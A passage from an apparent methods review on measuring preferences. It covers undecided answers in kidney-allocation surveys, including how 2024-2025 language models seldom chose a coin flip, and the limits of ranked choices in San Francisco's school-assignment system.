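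No single reason fitted everyone. The model based on closeness was best for 29 of the remaining 106 people, and the one based on both patients being deserving was best for 22. The model in which people hesitate unless one patient is better in every way was not the best for anyone. But the differences in fit were small. The typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer was 44 percent for the model with two deserving patients, 43 percent for closeness and 41 percent for a standard logistic model. Each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person, so chance may have determined which one fitted best for many people.

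A second group of 132 people judged the same pairs without the coin. The closeness model again did better than the standard one, with a typical probability of 63 percent against 58 percent. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that indecision also shapes forced choices. A simpler explanation may be that the closeness model could describe people who choose more consistently than the standard model could, whether or not they were ever undecided. The researchers restricted every weight to between −1 and 1, and in the closeness model the log-odds of A over B are twice the utility difference.

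Language models from 2024 and 2025 hardly ever chose to flip a coin when Dickerson and colleagues gave them that option. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. A developer who replaces human raters with models like these will get a clear choice for nearly every pair, including pairs that people would refuse to decide.

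Training can make models choose a coin flip over picking a patient, but it is harder to make them do so in the same cases as people. The researchers trained four small models on 3,960 answers from McElfresh's participants. The models then chose the coin in a substantial share of cases, but in more than 60 percent of these the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin. These figures may make the models look worse than they are, because if everyone flipped the coin in a random 30 percent of cases, a model that copied this rate perfectly would still miss 70 percent of people's coin flips.

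Adding a "can't decide" option is easy, but the answers are hard to interpret unless respondents can also say why. In the interviews, some people who struggled wanted more information about the patients, which they couldn't express by choosing a coin flip. Surveys can offer separate answers for "equally good", "neither" and "not enough information". If researchers treat them all as near-ties, as the heart-transplant study did with "too close to call", they can rule out a person's true weights. Researchers who need a forced choice can give the extra options to a random half of the sample and see how much the results change.

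### Options missing from the menu

Someone may have stable, carefully considered preferences between the options and still want something else. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* examines a system in San Francisco that asked families to rank public schools and used an algorithm to assign children according to the rankings. Families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for more diverse classrooms and more equal access to good schools. In 2018 it voted to redesign it, after schools had become more segregated.

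The case study attributes the failure partly to the limits of what rankings can express. Most families wanted a good school close to home. The district ran few school buses, so a parent without a car couldn't realistically choose a school across the city. A council of African American parents asked the district to create strong programmes in poorer neighbourhoods instead of sending children elsewhere, but no ranking of existing schools could convey that request. The district did give priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of these children got their first choice. Many still went to under-served schools because their families had ranked those schools first.

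An analyst who saw only the rankings would have concluded that these families were satisfied. The data could pass every test in this section, with stable answers, no cycles and no order effects, because the tests cover only choices between the options on offer.

The rankings also reflected what families had been able to find out about schools. Parents spent a lot of time on school tours and relied on friends for advice. White, well-off parents reported that their friends favoured the same few schools, which often had many white, well-off pupils. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. This is a problem for the idea that satisfying more preferences always makes a system better. It isn't a failure of measurement, because the algorithm followed the rankings that families submitted.

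*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* suggests letting families give weights to features of a school, such as its distance from home or its language programmes. This attribute-based utility could score any combination of features, so it could also show the district how much families would value a school that doesn't exist yet, though the case study doesn't mention this advantage. The heart-transplant study used imaginary policies in a similar way. But someone has to choose the features, and a family that cares about racism in the classroom can't give it a weight if it isn't on the list. The case study therefore proposes that the community discuss which features to include.

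The easiest way to check for missing options is to add "none of these" to the survey, with a box for saying what is missing. Researchers should ask this before they settle on the options. They should also include the people who find the existing options hardest to use, such as parents who have given up on the school system, because these people may never open the survey.
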